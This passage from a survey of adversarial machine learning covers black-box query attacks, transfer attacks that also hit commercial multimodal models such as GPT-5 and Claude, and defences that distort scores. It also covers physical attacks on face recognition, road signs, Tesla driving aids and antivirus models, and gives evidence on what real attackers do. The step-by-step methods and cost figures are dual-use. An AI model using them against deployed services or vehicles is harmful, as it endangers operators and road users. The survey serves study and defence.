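A substitute can also get around gradient masking, because it has usable gradients even if the target doesn't. Papernot and colleagues trained a local network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time with the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time with a substitute's. A higher success rate with a substitute is one of the warning signs of masked gradients from the previous section. When they trained the network with ε = 0.3 instead, the success rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, respectively.

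### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns scores, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of guessing it from a substitute model. The obvious method is to change one input value slightly, see how the score changes, and repeat for every other value. At two queries per value, a 299-by-299-pixel colour image would need 536,406 queries per gradient.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once in random directions. For m random directions u₁ to uₘ and a small step σ, they estimated the gradient of a score F as

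∇ₓF ≈ (1/2mσ) Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ

The attacker multiplies each direction by the change in score per unit along it, so directions that lower the score count in reverse, then averages the results. Suppose a service returns the score s of the four-pixel classifier, whose weights are (−1, 2, 0, −2). Along u = (1, 1, 1, −1), the score rises by 3 per unit, giving (3, 3, 3, −3). Along (1, −1, 1, 1), it falls by 5 per unit, giving (−5, 5, −5, −5). The average is (−1, 4, −1, −4). After four queries, the attacker has the right sign for all three pixels that affect the score, and FGSM and PGD only need the signs. Real images have far more pixels, so each estimate is much noisier. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate and fed the results into PGD.

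"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" reports tests of targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and random target labels. When the classifier returned a probability for every label, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. When it returned only the top label and its probability, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

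This more restricted setting resembles that of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that recognised several thousand categories but did not publish a list of them. For each picture it returned up to ten labels, with "confidence scores" that did not add up to 1. An attacker who wanted a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" would therefore start without a score for "dog".

Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog. They alternately raised the score for "dog" and moved the picture closer to the skiing photograph, always keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final picture looked like the skiers, and no pixel value differed from the skiing photograph by more than 0.1, but Google's top labels were "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%. In an earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), they also made an untargeted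 example from a picture of a rifle by lowering the scores of all gun-related labels. Each attack was demonstrated on one picture, and Ilyas and colleagues do not report how many queries either took. The medians above apply only to Inception v3.

In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Guo, Gardner and colleagues tested a method called SimBA on Google Cloud Vision. SimBA picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by a fixed amount. If the score for the correct label falls, SimBA keeps the change; otherwise it tries lowering the value instead. It then moves on to another value, without estimating a gradient. A variant adds or subtracts smooth wave patterns that cover the whole picture. On Google's service, the attack removed the original top three labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries each. One picture of camera equipment got the labels "Weapon"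 and "Gun".

### Searching with labels alone

Without scores, a small change to a picture usually reveals nothing, because the label stays the same. The exception is right beside a decision boundary, where small changes do flip the label. Lowd and Meek had used this fact against spam filters in 2005. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to deep networks with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large perturbation and makes it smaller:

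1. Start from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target category.
2. Move a short way in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original image.
3. Move slightly closer to the original.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat operations 2 to 4 until further progress is negligible.

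The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the steps are too long.

On three ImageNet networks, the final perturbations were about as small as those from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both need gradients. Defensive distillation hardly affected the attack on MNIST, because the labels don't depend on the size of the logits. On one of the ImageNet networks, the attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, but far fewer were enough to make the changes hard to see.

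Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise. The paper shows ten examples but gives no success rate.

The Boundary Attack discards every move that restores the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the information in those moves too. Starting from a point on the boundary, it tries about 100 small random moves in the first round and more in later ones. It adds up the moves that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the correct one. The result points roughly along the gradient, straight across the boundary. The attack takes a larger step in that direction, then uses a binary search to return to the boundary along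 the line towards the original image. The new point is usually closer to the original image than the last one, and the process repeats from there.

Chen and colleagues compared median ℓ2 perturbations on an ImageNet network for untargeted attacks:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

A perturbation of 2.30 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each one by about 1.5 steps out of 255. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median perturbation for them was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

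### Why examples transfer, and when they don't

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a substitute's gradient can be inaccurate and still give the right perturbation. For example, a substitute for the four-pixel classifier might have weights (−2, 1, 0.5, −1). All four are wrong, but the three for pixels that affect the target's score have the right signs. FGSM on the substitute therefore lowers the target's score by 5ε, as much as FGSM on the target itself. If the substitute also had the wrong sign for the second pixel, the score would fall by only ε.

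Papernot and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement in their MNIST networks. For each pixel, they compared how often the substitute's and the target's gradients were both positive with how often this would happen by chance. The signs were strongly correlated for all nine substitutes they tested, and agreed most often near the middle of the picture, where the digit is. This supports the idea that attacks transfer because the models have similar gradients, at least for simple images. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several other explanations, including a shared reliance on fragile patterns in the data (see "What makes an input adversarial").

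Success depends heavily on which model the attacker uses as a substitute and which model is the target. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested perturbations made on one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. When the task was to find the right caption for a picture, the attack succeeded 83.52% of the time against another version of CLIP but only 32.01% against ALBEF, a different matching model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links transfer to shared pretraining and shared network designs. It also warns that a low success rate is poor evidence that the target is robust, because the attacker may simply have chosen an unsuitable substitute.

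How a substitute was trained also affects how well its adversarial examples transfer. According to *RobustBlack*, examples made on ordinary networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones, apparently because they respond to larger and more meaningful parts of the picture. Publishing a robust model may therefore help people attack other models.

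Attackers who don't know which substitute network will work can use several at once. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples made on two other networks together, and 96% succeeded. They then trained one small network to imitate both. Examples made on that network succeeded 95% of the time and took 33 seconds per 10,000 images, down from 200 seconds. But the perturbations were large, averaging about 25 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed with changes that people can't see.

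Rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found no standard way of evaluating transfer, which they say may have biased the comparisons. A high average rate is also of limited use to an attacker who gets only one attempt, because it doesn't show whether a particular picture will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found this nearly impossible to predict reliably.

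Targeted examples transfer less often than untargeted ones because they must cause the same wrong label in both models, not just an error. Ilyas and colleagues describe an early test on Clarifai's service in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred. The gap persists in newer models that describe pictures in words. The attack in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), limited to changes of 8/255, fooled Claude 3.5 with 67% of images, but only 26% produced the intended description.

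Results on newer commercial models are mixed. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers altered pictures and their captions using ALBEF as the substitute, then asked small OpenAI models whether each pair matched. One existing attack, SGA, succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers conclude that the GPT-5 models are more robust, but the GPT-5 models may instead differ more from ALBEF. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the lower success of simple transfer on commercial models to a larger difference from the substitute, and its tests on them combine several substitutes with random changes to the input.

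Targeted transfer to large commercial models is still possible. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered picture of a pizza that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as elephants. The researchers submitted such pictures through the services' ordinary browser versions. Selected examples don't show how often the attack works.

### Disturbed scores, query limits and monitoring

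A service can make score-based attacks harder by returning misleading scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random number for every query. The highest logit stays the highest, so the label and the accuracy don't change, but the probabilities do.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels, and the top label's logit is 1 higher than the other's, which gives it a probability of 0.73. If an attacker's change to the input reduces that lead to 0.9, the probability should fall to 0.71. But if the service multiplies the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 2, a lead of 1 can produce any probability from 0.62 to 0.88, so the attacker can't tell from one reply whether the change helped.

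Dashtbani and colleagues report that this improved robustness to Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, by up to 80%. An attacker can reduce the randomness by averaging many replies to the same picture, as in the EOT attacks on earlier defences. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging and found that the attack then needed considerably more queries. Honest customers also get distorted scores, which matters if they use the scores to decide how far to trust a label.

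An earlier defence, AAA, distorts the scores in a fixed way instead. One version makes the attacker's loss rise and fall like a sine wave, so that an attack gets stuck in a dip. Dashtbani and colleagues overcame this defence with a simple change to the attack. After a set number of failed attempts to lower the loss, the attacker tries to raise it, then switches back after getting stuck at a peak. This raised success rates by more than 35%.

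Neither kind of distortion stops label-only attacks, but both force attackers to rely on them. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, label-only attacks need thousands of queries per image, while the best score-based attacks need only dozens.

The cost of those queries depends on the service. Guo and colleagues gave Google Cloud Vision's 2019 price as $1.50 per 1,000 images, and Chen and colleagues gave its limit as 1,800 requests per minute. The table applies both figures to the query counts above. All the counts except SimBA's come from attacks on research models, and attacking a commercial service may take more queries.

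| Attack on one image | Queries | Cost | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, limit in the Google test | 5,000 | $7.50 | 3 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, largest count in the table | 20,000 | $30 | 11 minutes |
| Ilyas and colleagues, targeted, top label and score only | 49,624 | $74 | 28 minutes |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted, run until it converges | 1.2 million | $1,800 | 11 hours |
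| Ilyas and colleagues, targeted, label only | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |

Prices and rate limits like these would make it impractical to alter thousands of pictures with the slower attacks, but they would hardly deter someone who needed only one. Monitoring could be a bigger obstacle, because query attacks submit thousands of near-copies of the same picture. Chen and colleagues note that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can divide the queries among several accounts, so a service would have to compare pictures across customers to detect the attack.

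Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train a substitute, after which they could make any number of adversarial examples without querying the service again. An attacker who uses public models as substitutes doesn't need to query the service at all before submitting the finished picture, so query limits and distorted scores have no effect on the attack.

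## Attacks through physical objects and on products in use

An attacker who submits a picture to an online service controls every pixel the classifier receives. When an attacker instead puts stickers on a road sign or wears a disguise, a camera produces the pixels, and the attacker may not control the distance, angle or light.

### What a perturbation must survive

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the difficulties of attacking the system a car uses to read road signs. The sign's size and angle in the picture change as the car moves, and the light and weather vary too. The attacker can change the sign but not the background. Printers cannot produce every colour, and they print many others slightly wrong. Changes to the sign must also be large enough for the camera to record.

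Small perturbations seem unlikely to work under these conditions. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks digitally and succeeded every time with changes averaging 1.7 steps out of 255 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, more than 13 times the average change in the digital attacks.

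Even so, Kurakin and colleagues found that some small perturbations survive. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. They attacked Inception v3, a laboratory model whose parameters they knew. The table shows its accuracy on 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack, with changes of up to 16 steps out of 255.

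| Attack | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative method aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

FGSM lost almost no effectiveness overall, because the camera also caused new mistakes that offset the ones it undid. The attack aimed at the least likely label was by far the strongest on the original files but the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns of pixel values, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

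An attack's success on a computer also did not reliably predict its success in print. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence before printing. Compared with choosing pictures at random, this made FGSM more effective, lowering accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%, but it made the basic iterative method less effective, raising accuracy to 60.0%.

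*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures, and simple attacks did worse. Printing removed the effect of ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of up to 16 steps. A modified attack computed the loss from the network's response to the printed and photographed picture, and often reduced accuracy to zero. Six pictures are too few to explain the difference from the 2016 result, but the modified attack shows how much an attacker gains by including the printer and camera in the calculation.

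### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general way to do this. This is the EOT method from the section on defences. Instead of attacking one picture, the attacker chooses a range of transformations that might occur between the object and the classifier, such as rotation, rescaling, dimmer light and camera noise. The attacker then looks for one perturbation that works well on average over all of them. Writing τ for a randomly chosen transformation and p_t for the probability that the classifier gives to the target label t, the problem is:

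maximise E_τ [ log p_t(τ(x + δ)) − λ · d(τ(x + δ), τ(x)) ]

E_τ is the average over the transformations. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, averages their gradients and moves x + δ in the resulting direction.

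The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows why the average matters. Its score is −x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₄ + 0.2, and a positive score means label A. Suppose the camera sometimes shifts the picture by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. The original image, (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4), scores 0.5 unshifted and 0.2 shifted, so both get label A.

| Perturbation, ε = 0.2 | Altered image | Score, unshifted | Score, shifted |
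|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| FGSM on the unshifted image | (0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| FGSM with the average gradient | (0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6) | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Ordinary FGSM changes the label of the unshifted image but makes the shifted image score even higher for A. The gradients of the two scores are (−1, 2, 0, −2) and (2, 0, −2, −1), and their average is (0.5, 1, −1, −1.5). Using the average changes both labels, but it lowers the unshifted score by 0.6 instead of 1.0, so that image is misclassified by a smaller margin. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

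For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and τ renders the object from some position in some light. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues altered the patterns of ten digital objects, with 20 random target labels for each. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label to 83.4% of the simulated views.

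They then made two of the objects with a colour 3D printer, after adding printing errors and camera noise to the range of transformations. The randomly chosen target label was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and the correct one in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and the correct one in ten. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

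Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "a practical concern in real-world systems". The turtle is strong evidence that a perturbation can survive changes of viewpoint, which some researchers had doubted. It is much weaker evidence that such attacks would work on systems in use, because the target was a published research model and the attackers had its parameters.

### Eyeglasses, stop signs and stickers

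Sharif and colleagues had already built some of the same ideas into a disguise. They printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and stuck it to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. To compute the pattern δ for a target person t, they solved

minimise Σₓ L(θ, x + δ, t) + a · TV(δ) + b · NPS(δ)

The sum covers many photographs of the wearer, so the pattern can't depend on one pose or expression. TV, the total variation, is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and cameras record such differences badly. NPS, the non-printability score, is large when the pattern uses colours that the printer can't produce. The constants a and b weight these two terms. During the calculation, the program moved and tilted the frames slightly at random, because glasses slip.

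Sharif, Bhagavatula and their co-author Lujo Bauer wore the glasses themselves. They tested two laboratory networks that they had adapted from a leading face-recognition network, and they knew the parameters of both. One network recognised ten people and the other 143.

| People the network knew | Wearer | Photographs in which it failed to recognise the wearer | Person to impersonate | Photographs it labelled as that person |
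|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% |
| 10 | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% |

The wearers used different patterns for avoiding recognition and for impersonation. Avoiding recognition was easier, as untargeted attacks generally are. On the smaller network, Sharif needed larger frames covering 10% of the image, perhaps because he was the only person in its training set who wore glasses. When the researchers required a minimum confidence before accepting a match, as a security system might, the success rate for impersonating Jovovich fell to 48.48%, and the two weakest impersonations never worked.

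The conditions also favoured the attack, since the wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues reasonably compare this to access control inside a building, but the tests give little evidence of how the attack would work against a camera in the street. They also report impersonating people to a commercial face-recognition system without knowing its internal workings. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), later researchers extended the approach to stickers and face masks, and trained networks to generate patterns that look like ordinary glasses.

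Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because a driver approaches them from changing distances and angles. They used photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, and restricted the perturbation to a few black and white rectangles that people might take for graffiti. Their main target was a classifier they had trained on 17 types of American sign. In a stationary test from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, it labelled the altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. They then filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the attack succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

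Both classifiers were laboratory models, and neither had to locate the sign in the picture. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand to match the ones they had used to compute the stickers. With less exact cropping, the first classifier labelled the sign as the intended speed limit in 70% of cases and the second in 60%, though they still failed to recognise a stop sign in 90% and 100% respectively. The first classifier's confidence in the speed limit wasn't very high either, ranging from 0.37 to 0.79 in the stationary test.

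A car needs a detector, which searches the whole scene and draws boxes around the objects it finds. To hide a sign, an attacker must fool the detector in many overlapping boxes of different sizes. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared in October of that year, but by December Eykholt's group had an improved attack that worked on the detector YOLO. NIST (2025) also mentions ShapeShifter, another attack designed for detectors.

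The glasses and the stop sign each required a perturbation for a particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that an attacker can place next to anything. They used a version of EOT that averages over different background pictures as well as over the sticker's position, size and angle:

choose the patch to maximise E [ log p_t(a random picture with the patch at a random place, size and angle) ]

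The sticker can have any colours, so ε doesn't limit it. In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, the ImageNet network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a small round sticker on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that because the network must give one label to a picture with several objects, it learns to label the most prominent one, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real toaster. In digital tests, a photograph of a toaster, the same size as the sticker, was much less effective.

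Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app, without knowing its model. The sticker worked to some extent, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. This is the paper's only result on a product. Attackers may still prefer visible patches to invisible perturbations, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who notice a patch may take it for art. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that an attacker with access to the camera can put on it, leaving the scene unchanged.

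### Tests on cars and antivirus software

In a product, the classifier is one component among several, and a wrong label matters only if the rest of the system acts on it. In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a group at the Chinese company Tencent, tested this on the lane detection in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Hiding a real lane line took so many changes to the road that a driver would notice them. Creating a false line took only three small stickers on the road at an intersection, which the system treated as a continuation of the lane. With automatic steering on, the car moved towards the oncoming lane.

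Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because drivers can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes at any time and should always be ready to do so. Tesla did not dispute in its reply that the mistake had passed through the rest of the system and reached the steering.

The security company McAfee published a similar test in February 2020. Its researchers stuck about five centimetres of black tape on a 35 mph sign, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3. A camera made by the Israeli company Mobileye, installed in two Tesla models from 2016, read the sign as 85. When the driver switched on the cruise control feature that uses the detected limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked. The researchers had started with stickers computed using their own sign classifiers, then simplified them until only the tape was left.

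Mobileye replied that people might misread the altered sign too, and that it had designed the camera to assist drivers rather than drive a car by itself. The first point has some merit, although a driver who knows the road would probably doubt an 85 mph limit there. A newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly in McAfee's tests, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye cameras in new cars.

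An attacker who alters a program doesn't have to deal with distance or light, but the program must still run. Cylance sold antivirus software that used a learned model to detect malicious programs before they ran. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that it had reverse-engineered the product and found that the model strongly favoured a particular video game. The researchers copied strings of text from the game and added them to the end of malicious programs. The extra text didn't change how the programs ran, but the model now classified most of them as safe. Good-word attacks on spam filters in the mid-2000s worked the same way.

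NIST calls the method a universal evasion attack. Cylance disputed the word "universal", saying the method bypassed one component of its product in certain circumstances, and released a fix. Evading the model did not necessarily mean evading the whole system, because other defenses on a customer's computer could still have stopped some of the programs. NIST says that this and similar demonstrations on security products did not lead to attacks in the wild.

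More recent work on vehicles concerns distance rather than labels. A pair of cameras side by side sees a nearby object in slightly different places, and software calculates the distance from the shift between the two pictures:

distance = (focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras) / shift in pixels

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.2 metres apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their pictures. To measure that shift, the software must work out which point in one picture matches which point in the other. If the back of the car has a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels, a match one repeat off looks as good as the correct one. A shift of 25 pixels would put the car at 8 metres, and a shift of 15 would put it at about 13.

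The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that uses this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi's group and researchers at two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. A sudden stop could endanger the vehicles behind.

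The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They tested their approach in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's own test site, not on a commercial car in traffic. A striped fence can have the same effect as a deliberate attack. This made possible a more general repair than training models on more striped pictures. The group changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond to such patterns differently.

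### What attackers do

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Their best-known evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to judge whether a web page imitates a known brand and passes uncertain cases to a human analyst. According to NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the images, without using optimisation.

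This does not mean that 2.2% of phishing pages are adversarial examples. In slides for a February 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. They say that most were unlike anything in the training data, and that they examined only a small subset of the rest. The sample also leaves out pages that the detector confidently accepted, which are the kind a phisher who used gradients well would produce. The study is good evidence that crude methods work on a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

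Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers plausibly use simple methods to save effort and money. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries, the usual measure of effort in research papers, did not reflect the time people spent. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave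 any cost in money.

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of websites without mentioning phishing. Some were phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. A few well-made ones deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. Heavy blurring may therefore help a page evade the detector but make people more likely to notice that it is fake. Conversely, a perfect copy of a bank's website would deceive people but is what the detector is built to catch.

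Other systems use several automatic checks. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has layers that combine learned models with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. An attack that works 90% of the time on one model could almost always fail against the whole system. But extra layers don't guarantee safety, as the Tesla test showed, because later components may accept the first one's output without checking it.

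Criminals have tried to deceive deployed models. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that American states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others. In 2022 US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These were evasion attacks, but none required computing a model's gradients. Whether such crude disguises count as adversarial examples depends on the definition, which is discussed in the next section.

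The evidence from 2025 and 2026 has not changed this picture much. NIST's March 2025 review gives no example of criminals using optimised perturbations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't normally see such a system's parameters or query it, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

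*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but points out that a criminal could instead try random changes and keep those that work best. An investigator who found only the finished file might not be able to tell which method produced it.

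## What makes an input adversarial

Most definitions of an adversarial example require that the input is close to an ordinary one, that the model gets it wrong, and that someone made it to cause the error. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, includes all three conditions in one sentence, which describes inputs that people craft to mislead a model by making small changes to data it would otherwise classify correctly. Many real cases meet only some of these conditions. For example, a man who wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service meant to deceive it and succeeded, but his disguised face did not have to stay close to any particular picture.

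### Three definitions of error

Whether a model's label for a changed input is wrong depends on what one compares it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature. Here x is the original input, x′ is a changed input within the budget, f is the model, and c gives the correct label for any input:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's label differs from its label for the original.
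- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's label differs from the correct label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's label differs from the correct label of the changed input.

The first section's condition for an untargeted attack, f(x + δ) ≠ y, uses the corrupted-instance definition, because y is the correct label of the original input x.

A model that takes a single number as input shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the correct label is positive above 0 and negative below it, but the model answers "positive" only above 0.2, so it is wrong between 0 and 0.2. The table shows six changes an attacker could make.

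| Change | Model's label | Correct label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.1 | + to − | + to + | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 to −0.05 | + to − | + to − | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | − to − | + to + | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | − to + | + to + | Yes | No | No |
| 0.1 to −0.05 | − to − | + to − | No | Yes | No |
| −0.05 to 0.1 | − to − | − to + | No | No | Yes |

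Moving the input from 0.3 to −0.05 changes the model's label only because the correct label changes, and the model is right both times. The model mislabels both 0.1 and 0.15, so an attacker gains nothing by moving the input from one to the other. Moving it from 0.1 to 0.3 corrects a mistake. Mu and Lim ask whether the original should then count as adversarial relative to its correctly labelled neighbour. They adopt the usual definition, under which the model must label the original correctly, so the question does not arise.

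Diochnos and colleagues also describe a stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues. It requires both a corrupted instance and an error-region mistake, and it subtracts the errors the model was already making. Only the change from 0.3 to 0.1 meets this definition.

All three definitions agree if the model labels the original correctly and the change doesn't affect the correct label, because then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are equal. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that both conditions nearly hold for accurate models and small changes. The choice of definition therefore makes little difference to most of the experiments on photographs described so far.

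The choice of definition can make a large difference. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of on-off switches, each equally likely to be on or off. Suppose the correct label is positive when five particular switches are on, but the model has learned to require those five and 95 others. In a random input, about 50 of these 100 switches are off, so changing the model's prediction takes about 50 flips on average, and the model looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But an attacker can turn on whichever of the five switches are off, which makes the correct label positive while the model still predicts negative. By the error-region definition, six flips are always enough to produce an adversarial example.

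A perfect model has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it never gives a wrong label. Under the other two definitions it can still seem fragile, because an attacker can push an input across the true boundary between classes, and the model will correctly change its label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that adversarial examples are inevitable in high-dimensional data, even for perfect classifiers. The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it does not mean that a perfect classifier makes mistakes.

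Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition, and rightly note that it is the only one that guarantees a wrong answer. They also used it to prove a limit on robustness. If a model is wrong on 1% of random strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker who may change about 117 bits can raise its error rate to 50%. Such theorems are less informative about photographs, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes of images are concentrated in much smaller regions than the theorems usually assume.

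The practical drawback of the error-region definition is that it requires c(x′), the correct label of an input that nobody has labelled yet.

### When the correct label changes and the prediction doesn't

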